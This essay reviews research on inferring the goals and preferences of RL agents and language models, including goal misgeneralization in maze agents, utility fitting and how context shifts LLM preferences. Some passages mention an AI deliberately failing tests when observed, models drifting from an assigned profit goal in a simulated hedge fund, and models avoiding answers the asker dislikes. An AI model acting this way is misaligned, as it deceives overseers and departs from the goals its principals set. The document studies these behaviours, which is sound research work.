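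Visibility didn't fully explain the preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built smaller mazes in which the yellow gem and the red line were always visible, and trained 100 agents. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and its training mazes. Most still strongly preferred the gem.

Researchers sometimes create the imbalance on purpose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish. The network received the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times, because the researchers wanted a clear case of a mouse that learned to seek the dish. This is a sensible way to produce goal misgeneralization for study. But a mouse trained like this may go to the dish because the dish was easier to learn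 about, and its choice is weak evidence about dishes and cheese in general.

Ease can influence language models too. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, most models were more inclined than people to choose the easier goals and to choose the same goal again on the next trial. If one option in a conflict test is easier, a model may sometimes choose it for that reason.

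### When neither candidate is right

Ramanauskas and Şimşek next replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem. If we still labelled the agents' goals "colour" and "shape", we would have to say that the same training produces agents that pursue colour when the line is red, but many that pursue shape when it is green.

Their explanation is that many agents had learned neither colour nor shape as people understand them. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the red grid can't detect a green line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green grid detects both objects, and the green line looks just like the line it was trained to reach.

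To check this, the researchers gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds. The agents' preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of colour grid explains much but not all of that variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape mattered to it.

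An agent may also fail to pursue either candidate goal because it cannot navigate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in another of their games, where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. They confirmed that their mice still did well in mazes with the cheese in that corner, and they counted how often the mice reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Mice that were bad at finding the cheese tended to be good at reaching the corner, so they could still navigate.

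Some supposed conflicts may not be real, so each one is worth checking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues place walls at random, and the walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every route is then equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so going to the corner is no evidence against that goal. Their measure of *regret* accounts for such cases by subtracting the agent's score from the best score any policy could get in the same maze. They use it to choose training mazes, but researchers could also calculate it separately for each candidate goal in a test maze. High regret for both goals would mean that the agent was serving neither well.

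### One mouse, many averages

Now suppose that the candidates are right, both objects are easy to see, and the mouse can reach either of them. It goes to the cheese in 95% of mazes where the cheese is near and in 45% where it is far. If p is the share of mazes with near cheese, its average is

p × 95% + (1 − p) × 45%.

A test with equal numbers of near and far mazes gives 70%, and one where nine in ten mazes are far gives 50%. Researchers could report a clear preference for cheese in the first case and indifference in the second, even though the mouse is the same. By changing the mix of mazes, they could get any figure from 45% to 95%.

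The mix of near and far mazes can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a second mouse goes to the cheese in 90% of near mazes and 40% of far ones, which is less often than the first mouse at both distances. If nine in ten of its test mazes are near, it scores 85% overall, while the first mouse, tested mostly on far mazes, scores 50%.

Very different mice can also have the same average score. A score of 70% could come from a mouse that chooses cheese 70% of the time in every maze, or from a group of ten mice, seven of which always choose cheese and three of which never do. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents show that such differences can arise from the random seed alone, so an average over agents may not describe any of them.

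The 70% average is a good forecast of how often the mouse will choose the cheese in later mazes with the same mix of near and far, but it doesn't describe what the mouse wants in any particular maze. Twenty near mazes and twenty far ones would be enough to reveal a difference this large, since the mouse would choose the cheese about 19 times in the near mazes and 9 times in the far ones.

Breaking results down by test condition can reveal failures that an average would hide. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, tried 122 positions for the cheese, and mapped how well each trained mouse did at each position. Some mice that did well almost everywhere failed at certain positions.

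### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the conflict test to language models to find out whether a model that sees a user's choices learns the user's values or only superficial preferences about style.

The test first links a value to a style, then separates them. In one example, a user chooses between AI agents for legal work. The user repeatedly prefers an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback to one that corrects past errors and gives feedback only when necessary. Either feature would explain these choices. The model then has to predict the user's choice between two new agents:

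- one that avoids harm and gives feedback only when necessary;
- one that corrects past errors and gives frequent feedback.

A prediction of the first choice follows the value, and a prediction of the second follows the style. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers used 11 values, 20 pairs of opposite styles and eight settings such as healthcare and finance. They tested nine models from the Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 families, all released by April 2025. The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below chance, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Showing a model 40 of the user's earlier choices instead of five made almost no difference.

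This is good evidence that something pulled these models towards the style. It doesn't follow that they "generalise style", because the average fits several patterns. If a model follows the value in a share v of questions and guesses in a share g, its score is

v + g/2.

A model that follows the value in 30% of questions and the style in the other 70% scores 0.30. A model that never follows the value, but follows the style in 40% of questions and guesses in the other 60%, also scores 0.30.

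The score also varied with the user's preferred value. It was 0.51 for respect for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, which here means concern for everyone's welfare and not just the user's. A score of 0.51 is almost exactly what guessing would give, but it could also come from a model that reliably follows tradition in some situations and style in others. Repeating each question would help distinguish the two explanations, since a guessing model should change its answers.

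The models' agreement suggests that much of the variation isn't guessing. On average, two models gave the same answer to 74% of questions. If each had followed the value in about 30% of questions, independently of the other, they would have agreed on about 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Something about the questions, perhaps the values involved, the wording or even the order of the options, must have moved the models in the same direction, and the overall average doesn't show this.

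The instructions also mattered. On a smaller set of questions, telling models to follow the user's underlying values raised the average from 0.30 to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the style.

It is also unclear whether following the value is the correct answer. Some people care more about how often they get feedback than about which of two worthy principles an agent puts first, and the user's earlier choices fit that preference equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. Their three studies with people showed, among other things, that people could tell values from styles and matched each option to its intended value and style with 98% accuracy. None of the studies gave people the separated test, so nobody knows whether people would score above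 0.5.

Style may have been easier to notice than value. When the researchers told models which value the user preferred, the models chose the matching option 95% of the time, though value and style still favored the same option in those questions. The researchers suspect that models have trouble working out the value from the user's choices, which would be a limit on ability.

Most importantly for questions about goals, the models were predicting *a user's* choice. A model that didn't care about feedback could still score 0 if it thought the user did. The benchmark is relevant to whether an assistant will understand the people it acts for. To learn about a model's own preferences, researchers would have to let the model choose for itself.

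### A test that does not assume one goal

A design that combines parts of the existing studies could avoid many of these problems. The game with cheese and a dish is a good place to start, because a dish is easier to remove than a corner. The table lists the kinds of trial the design would need.

| Objects in the maze | What the trial measures |
|---|---|
| Cheese only | Whether the mouse goes to cheese, and can reach it |
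| Dish only | Whether the dish attracts the mouse when it has no rival |
| Neither | Where the mouse goes without a target |
| Cheese and an invisible dish | How often the mouse reaches the dish by accident |
| Cheese and a dish, apart | Which one wins |
| Cheese, a dish and a compromise | Whether the mouse trades one off against the other |

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, agents heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated a score of 80% as a full preference. When both objects were invisible, some agents still reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. These agents must have had a way of searching that didn't depend on seeing a target.

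A compromise helps show how goals combine, because an agent that adds up its goals may accept a compromise that an agent with one active goal at a time would refuse. In a maze, the compromise would have to be something new, such as a few crumbs on a saucer. It would need its own trials, since the mouse might ignore it only because it was unfamiliar. Compromises are easier to write for language models. In the legal example, an agent could take moderate care to avoid harm and give feedback once a week.

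Every kind of trial should appear in every context, and researchers should choose the contexts in advance. For the mouse, they might vary its distance from the cheese, its distance from the dish, and the distance between the cheese and the dish. These distances should vary independently as far as the maze allows, unlike those in Mini and colleagues' mazes. Researchers should also control difficulty. The rotated and reflected grids in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* are a good model because the shortest route stays the same length.

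The report should then state, for each context, how often the mouse went to the cheese, the dish, the compromise or none of them. A single ratio would have the same problems as the shape share. Researchers should also train several agents with different seeds and report each agent's results separately.

### Predicting new contexts

To find out what kind of goal produced the counts, researchers can fit rival models to some contexts and see which best predicts the others. They should hold out whole contexts, not just random mazes, because a model that has memorised the contexts will do well on more mazes of the same kinds.

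Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 95% of the time from 4 steps away and 45% of the time from 16, and researchers hold out all the mazes with cheese at 10 steps. One model has the mouse switch between two fixed habits at some distance, so at 10 steps it predicts either 95% or 45%. In another, the attraction of the cheese fades steadily with distance. If the logarithm of the odds of choosing cheese falls in a straight line, its value halfway is

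½ × [ln(0.95/0.05) + ln(0.45/0.55)] ≈ ½ × (2.94 − 0.20) = 1.37,

which corresponds to a probability of about 80%. If the mouse then chose the cheese in 81 of 100 new mazes, the switching model would be in serious trouble.

The result still wouldn't show how many goals the mouse has. One goal that gives less weight to distant rewards would produce a steady decline, and so would two motivations whose relative strength changed gradually. Both models could fit the choices at the same distances. Their predictions might differ on the compromise trials, so researchers should fit the models to the simple choices and then test their predictions on the compromises.

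A conflict test can refute any sufficiently precise claim about the mouse's goal. "The mouse wants cheese and doesn't care about dishes" fails if the mouse reliably seeks the dish when there is no cheese. "The mouse always values cheese more than the dish, however far away the cheese is" fails if the mouse chooses a nearer dish over distant cheese, provided that cheese-only trials show it can find cheese at that distance and the extra effort of reaching the cheese can't explain the choice. The test can also refute the claim that the mouse has no preference, or that its preference is the same in all the contexts tested. It can't refute the claim that the mouse has *some* single goal, because a complicated enough goal can fit any pattern of choices.

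Even a well-run test will leave other explanations open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes how training can fail to distinguish between goals, and a set of tests can fail in the same way. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants yellow things will behave alike until a test includes yellow things that aren't cheese, or cheese that isn't yellow. Correctly predicting the mouse's behavior also doesn't show whether it represents the cheese as something to reach or follows a learned rule that usually leads there. Changing the network's internal activity, as researchers did with the maze mouse, can help answer that question.

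*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when that served its goal. A mouse in a maze doesn't pose this problem, but a more capable agent can. For such an agent, being tested is itself a context, and researchers can compare it with being unobserved only if they can make the agent believe that nobody is watching.

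## Whether language models keep the same preferences across contexts

Researchers can easily test a language model in many contexts by asking it to choose between two described outcomes, then repeating the question thousands of times with different wording or in the middle of different tasks. If the model's choices change, an observer can always explain them with one goal that mentions the context, so the useful test is whether a goal that doesn't mention the context also predicts them. Such a goal usually predicts choices between very different outcomes, but often fails to predict choices between similar ones.

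### One scale for 500 outcomes

The best-known case for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and collected choices between them from 23 language models. They then gave each outcome a utility in four steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes labelled A and B, and ask it to reply with one letter. Repeat the question, usually ten times, and swap the order of the outcomes.
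2. Record how often each outcome won.
3. Give every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjust these numbers until they reproduce the recorded shares as closely as possible.
4. Ask about more pairs, favouring outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far, and fit the numbers again.

The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

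where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The procedure assigns utilities even to a model that answers at random, so the utilities are evidence of real preferences only if they fit the model's answers well. One check is whether preferences among three outcomes are circular. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers were circular for fewer than 1%. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge had fewer circular preferences, and their fitted utilities predicted more of their choices correctly. The utilities also predicted some answers to questions that didn't offer a choice between A and B. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire at a particular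 museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on wording. The utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. Putting a long software problem before the question also made little difference.

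None of these changes altered the model's role. When the researchers told a model that it was a particular American politician, its utilities changed greatly. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. This would be expected under the persona selection model, in which such preferences belong to the character. The result also means that the stable utilities may describe only the Assistant.

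### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

Most real requests don't assign the model a character or ask it a bare question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) therefore put the choices inside ordinary writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video-blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The model reasoned within the task for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing A or B. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices.

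In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits in five contexts. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. Comparing each model's choices on each trait between every pair of contexts gave 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, while chance would produce about 5%. The figure was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the factual traits.

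In Llama-3.3-70B, 37% of comparisons between contexts showed significant differences. Trhlik and colleagues ran two controls on this model. Paraphrasing the question produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changing how randomly the model picks its words produced them in 5%. The task therefore has an effect beyond the run-to-run noise that the "Hot Mess" study measured.

With this many choices, even a small shift can be statistically significant. The size of a shift can be measured by the change in the gap between the average ranks of countries in the richer "Global North" and those in the "Global South". On matters of taste, this gap moved by an average of 1.9 places as the task changed. All five models ranked the South relatively higher in video blogs and the North relatively higher in the neutral version. The neutral version therefore has its own tendencies, and researchers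 can't treat it as an average of the other contexts.

The other experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes, covering human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, world events and the model's own fate. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

These results are compatible because the outcomes differ so much in importance. If a model always ranks saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, the overall correlation stays high even when outcomes of similar importance change places. The order changed most among animals and among human lives in different regions, and least among world events. Some changes concern safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in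 six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

### How firm are the exchange rates?

Utilities can also be used to estimate how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, this ratio was 2.47 times as large in the context where it was highest as in the context where it was lowest. In such a pair, an outcome worth twice as much as the other in one context could be worth nearly five times as much in another.

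The 2.47 figure compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so it makes the rates look less stable than they usually are. For the median pair, the average change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Ratios also vary greatly when the utility in the denominator is near 0, which probably explains why a few pairs changed more than thirtyfold.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a result based on fitting the utility of saving N lives from a given group with the curve

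U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two groups have the same a, one life from group 1 is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives from group 2. For example, if a is 0.5 and b₁ is 1.15 higher than b₂, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10. If a change of context reduces the gap to 0.80, the rate falls to e^1.6, or about 5. Because a small change in utility can halve the rate, I trust the direction of such a preference more than the rate itself.

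### Does capability make preferences steadier?

Trhlik and colleagues describe their smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the steadiest and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most sensitive to context. In the country experiment, 15 of Llama's 60 comparisons were significant, against 33 of Claude's. These results seem to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models improve.

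The two groups measured different things. A model that ranks A above B above C in a news article, and C above B above A in a Reddit post, has no circular preferences in either context. Greater capability could make a model both more consistent within each task and more responsive to the difference between tasks.

Claude's greater sensitivity also depends on the measure. In the utility experiment, 33% of Claude's changes in rank were significant, compared with 12% of Llama's, but the average outcome moved about as far for both models (2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama). Claude's changes may have been easier to detect because it answered repeated questions more consistently. Claude's exchange rates did vary more, by a factor of 3.68 for the median pair, compared with 1.69 for Llama.

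*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives evidence on the other side. In one test, researchers used a model's responses under two framings to predict its responses under a third. More capable models were more coherent across settings, so researchers needed less information about the particular setting to predict their behaviour.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to start work on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were Quora questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend may come from weaker models' tendency to favour an option because of whether it comes first or second. When models with a strong tendency of this kind were excluded, the correlation was −0.60. For professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which chance could easily produce. There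 is decent evidence that capability makes preferences more consistent within one kind of choice, but the evidence on consistency across contexts is mixed.

### The model's preference or the genre's?

A choice a model makes for a Reddit post might show only what the model predicts such a post would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. This distinction matters for identifying the model's preferences, though not for predicting its text.

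A task may work like an implicit instruction about what matters. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied this with explicit instructions. In one of their stories, a speaker has tasted a friend's cake and must choose how to describe it. The researchers explained the models' choices with a weighted sum of three aims:

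U = w₁ × being informative + w₂ × being kind + w₃ × projecting a chosen balance of the two.

Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted the weight it gave to each in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions did in people. The context, such as whether the text is a school essay or a Reddit post, could also shift these weights even if nobody mentions them.

To help tell whether a model's choices in Reddit posts reflect the genre or its own preferences, researchers could ask it, in a separate conversation, to predict what a typical Reddit user would choose. If its choices in the posts matched this prediction, and it returned to its usual choices as soon as it chose for itself, the genre would be the better explanation.

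Researchers could also interrupt the model halfway through a post and let it choose between two tasks to do next. Wang and colleagues offered this kind of choice, but not during a post. The post's readers would never see the choice, so the model would have less reason to fit it to the genre. If working on a Reddit post still changed which task the model picked, the context would have affected more than the content of the post.

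In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between tasks and found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted the choices. In Gemma-3-27B, adding this direction to the activity on the words describing one task and subtracting it from the activity on the words describing the other could raise the first task's share of choices from about 1% to about 99%. If a Reddit task changed the model's written choices but not its activity along this direction, that would favour the genre explanation.

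Even if the activity changed as well, the preference might still belong to a character. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an "evil" persona, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones along the direction they had found with the ordinary Assistant, reversing the usual order. The direction also predicted the evil persona's choices, though weakly (a correlation of 0.24). The characters seem to value different things using some of the same internal mechanisms. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference that stayed the same across all the characters, and the model may have no preference of its own beneath the different genres.

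### Making one option better

Another test of coherence is to keep the context fixed and improve one of the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer a better version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times.

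A ladder passed against a given statement if the models chose each step over that statement at least as often as the step before. A ladder whose steps won 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of choices would pass, but it would fail if the fifth step won only 48%. The average pass rate across 16 versions of the models was 59.5%. When the same models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

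Larger models weren't reliably better, as the pass rates for the GPT-5.4 family show. Reasoning before the answer helped all three.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model. GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The pass rate is a strange measure because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a ladder fail, while a model that rejects all seven steps every time passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but was the least likely to show a significant trend across the steps, so some of its passes probably came from choices that the improvements didn't affect. Other models responded to the improvements, but not smoothly. Knowing the step helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues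 had held back, so the low pass rates don't mean the answers were random.

The results also varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, a model could have a fairly definite ranking of lives saved but no settled ranking of freedoms.

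### Coherent about money, distracted by the menu

Investments are easier to study than freedoms because two numbers can describe them completely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between portfolios with a stated average return and standard deviation, which measures risk. After correcting for the order of the options, they found that every model always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Circular preferences were rare in most models.

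They summarised each model's choices with the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. All 12 models disliked risk, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose that portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. Using the unrounded estimates, the formula gives A 4.6 and B 7.8 for Qwen, which should choose B. For Ministral it gives A 3.6 and B −3.6, so Ministral should choose A.

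The models were much less consistent about features that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. This is harmless in itself, since the outcome is the same. Mazeika and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in close choices and argued that a model that has to answer expresses indifference by always picking the same letter.

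Indifference doesn't explain another of Buchanan and Foster's results. They added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which shouldn't affect the choice between those two. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how little the odds between the original portfolios changed:

score = 2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and a score of 0.920 to a change of about 17%.

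Even a fifteenfold shift in the odds may not change which portfolio a model prefers. If a model preferred A by 99 to 1, it would still choose A about 87% of the time after the odds fell by that much. In a close choice, the same shift could reverse the preference. The order of a model's preferences can therefore be much steadier than their strength, which also fits Trhlik and colleagues' results on rankings and exchange rates.

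### Will a model work for what it prefers?

People usually try harder for rewards they want more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which reward each writer had expected.

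| Difference between the two prompts | Entry that the table counts | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the model prefers, or one it ranks low | Preferred reward | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, or none | Appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

A preferred reward made no detectable difference, either overall or for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse, that the judges could tell the difference, and that the models didn't simply ignore the reward for winning.

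This is good evidence against assuming that a high utility works as a motive, but weaker evidence that the utilities mean nothing. In three of the four subject areas, both rewards saved lives, and a person who would rather save one species than another might still write equally well for both. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, or learned that an assistant should do good work whoever benefits. A better test would compare a reward the model strongly prefers with one it dislikes, and would actually deliver the reward.

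Wang and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing choices with real consequences, because the models had to do what they chose. When a model could do a short or a long version of the same task, it usually chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of similar length. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. So preferences seem to affect which task a model takes on, even if they don't affect how well it writes for a promised reward.

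### Keeping a goal that someone assigned

An agent's own earlier actions are also part of its context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated hedge fund, while news and messages pressed them to favour companies with lower emissions. Every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to the assigned goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

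The researchers then let other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted towards the environmental goal. The instruction to maximise profit was still in place, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure before, now drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in all the stock-trading tests.

Some of this drift may have been confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal fully when the prompt didn't explicitly say that it applied to shares the fund already held, but did so consistently with a clearer prompt. The experiment also concerns assigned goals, which could be more or less stable than preferences from training. But it exposes a gap in the preference studies, which mostly ask each question in a fresh conversation and so could miss a change in a model's preferences after a long record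 of acting on different ones.

### Which preferences carry over

Models seem to rank very different outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, at least while they remain the Assistant. This order held across translations and writing tasks, and models were similarly reliable at rejecting a portfolio that was worse in every respect. The order of similar outcomes seems to depend much more on context, as do exchange rates and the strength of preferences. A model's preference for saving a life over receiving $100 can therefore probably be assumed in a new context, but a preference between lives in two regions needs testing in each context where it matters.

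Different models can share a preference in one context that none of them keeps in another. When Wang and colleagues let 20 models write about anything they liked, another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". When they gave the same models free time with web search and a computer for running programs, their interests diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.
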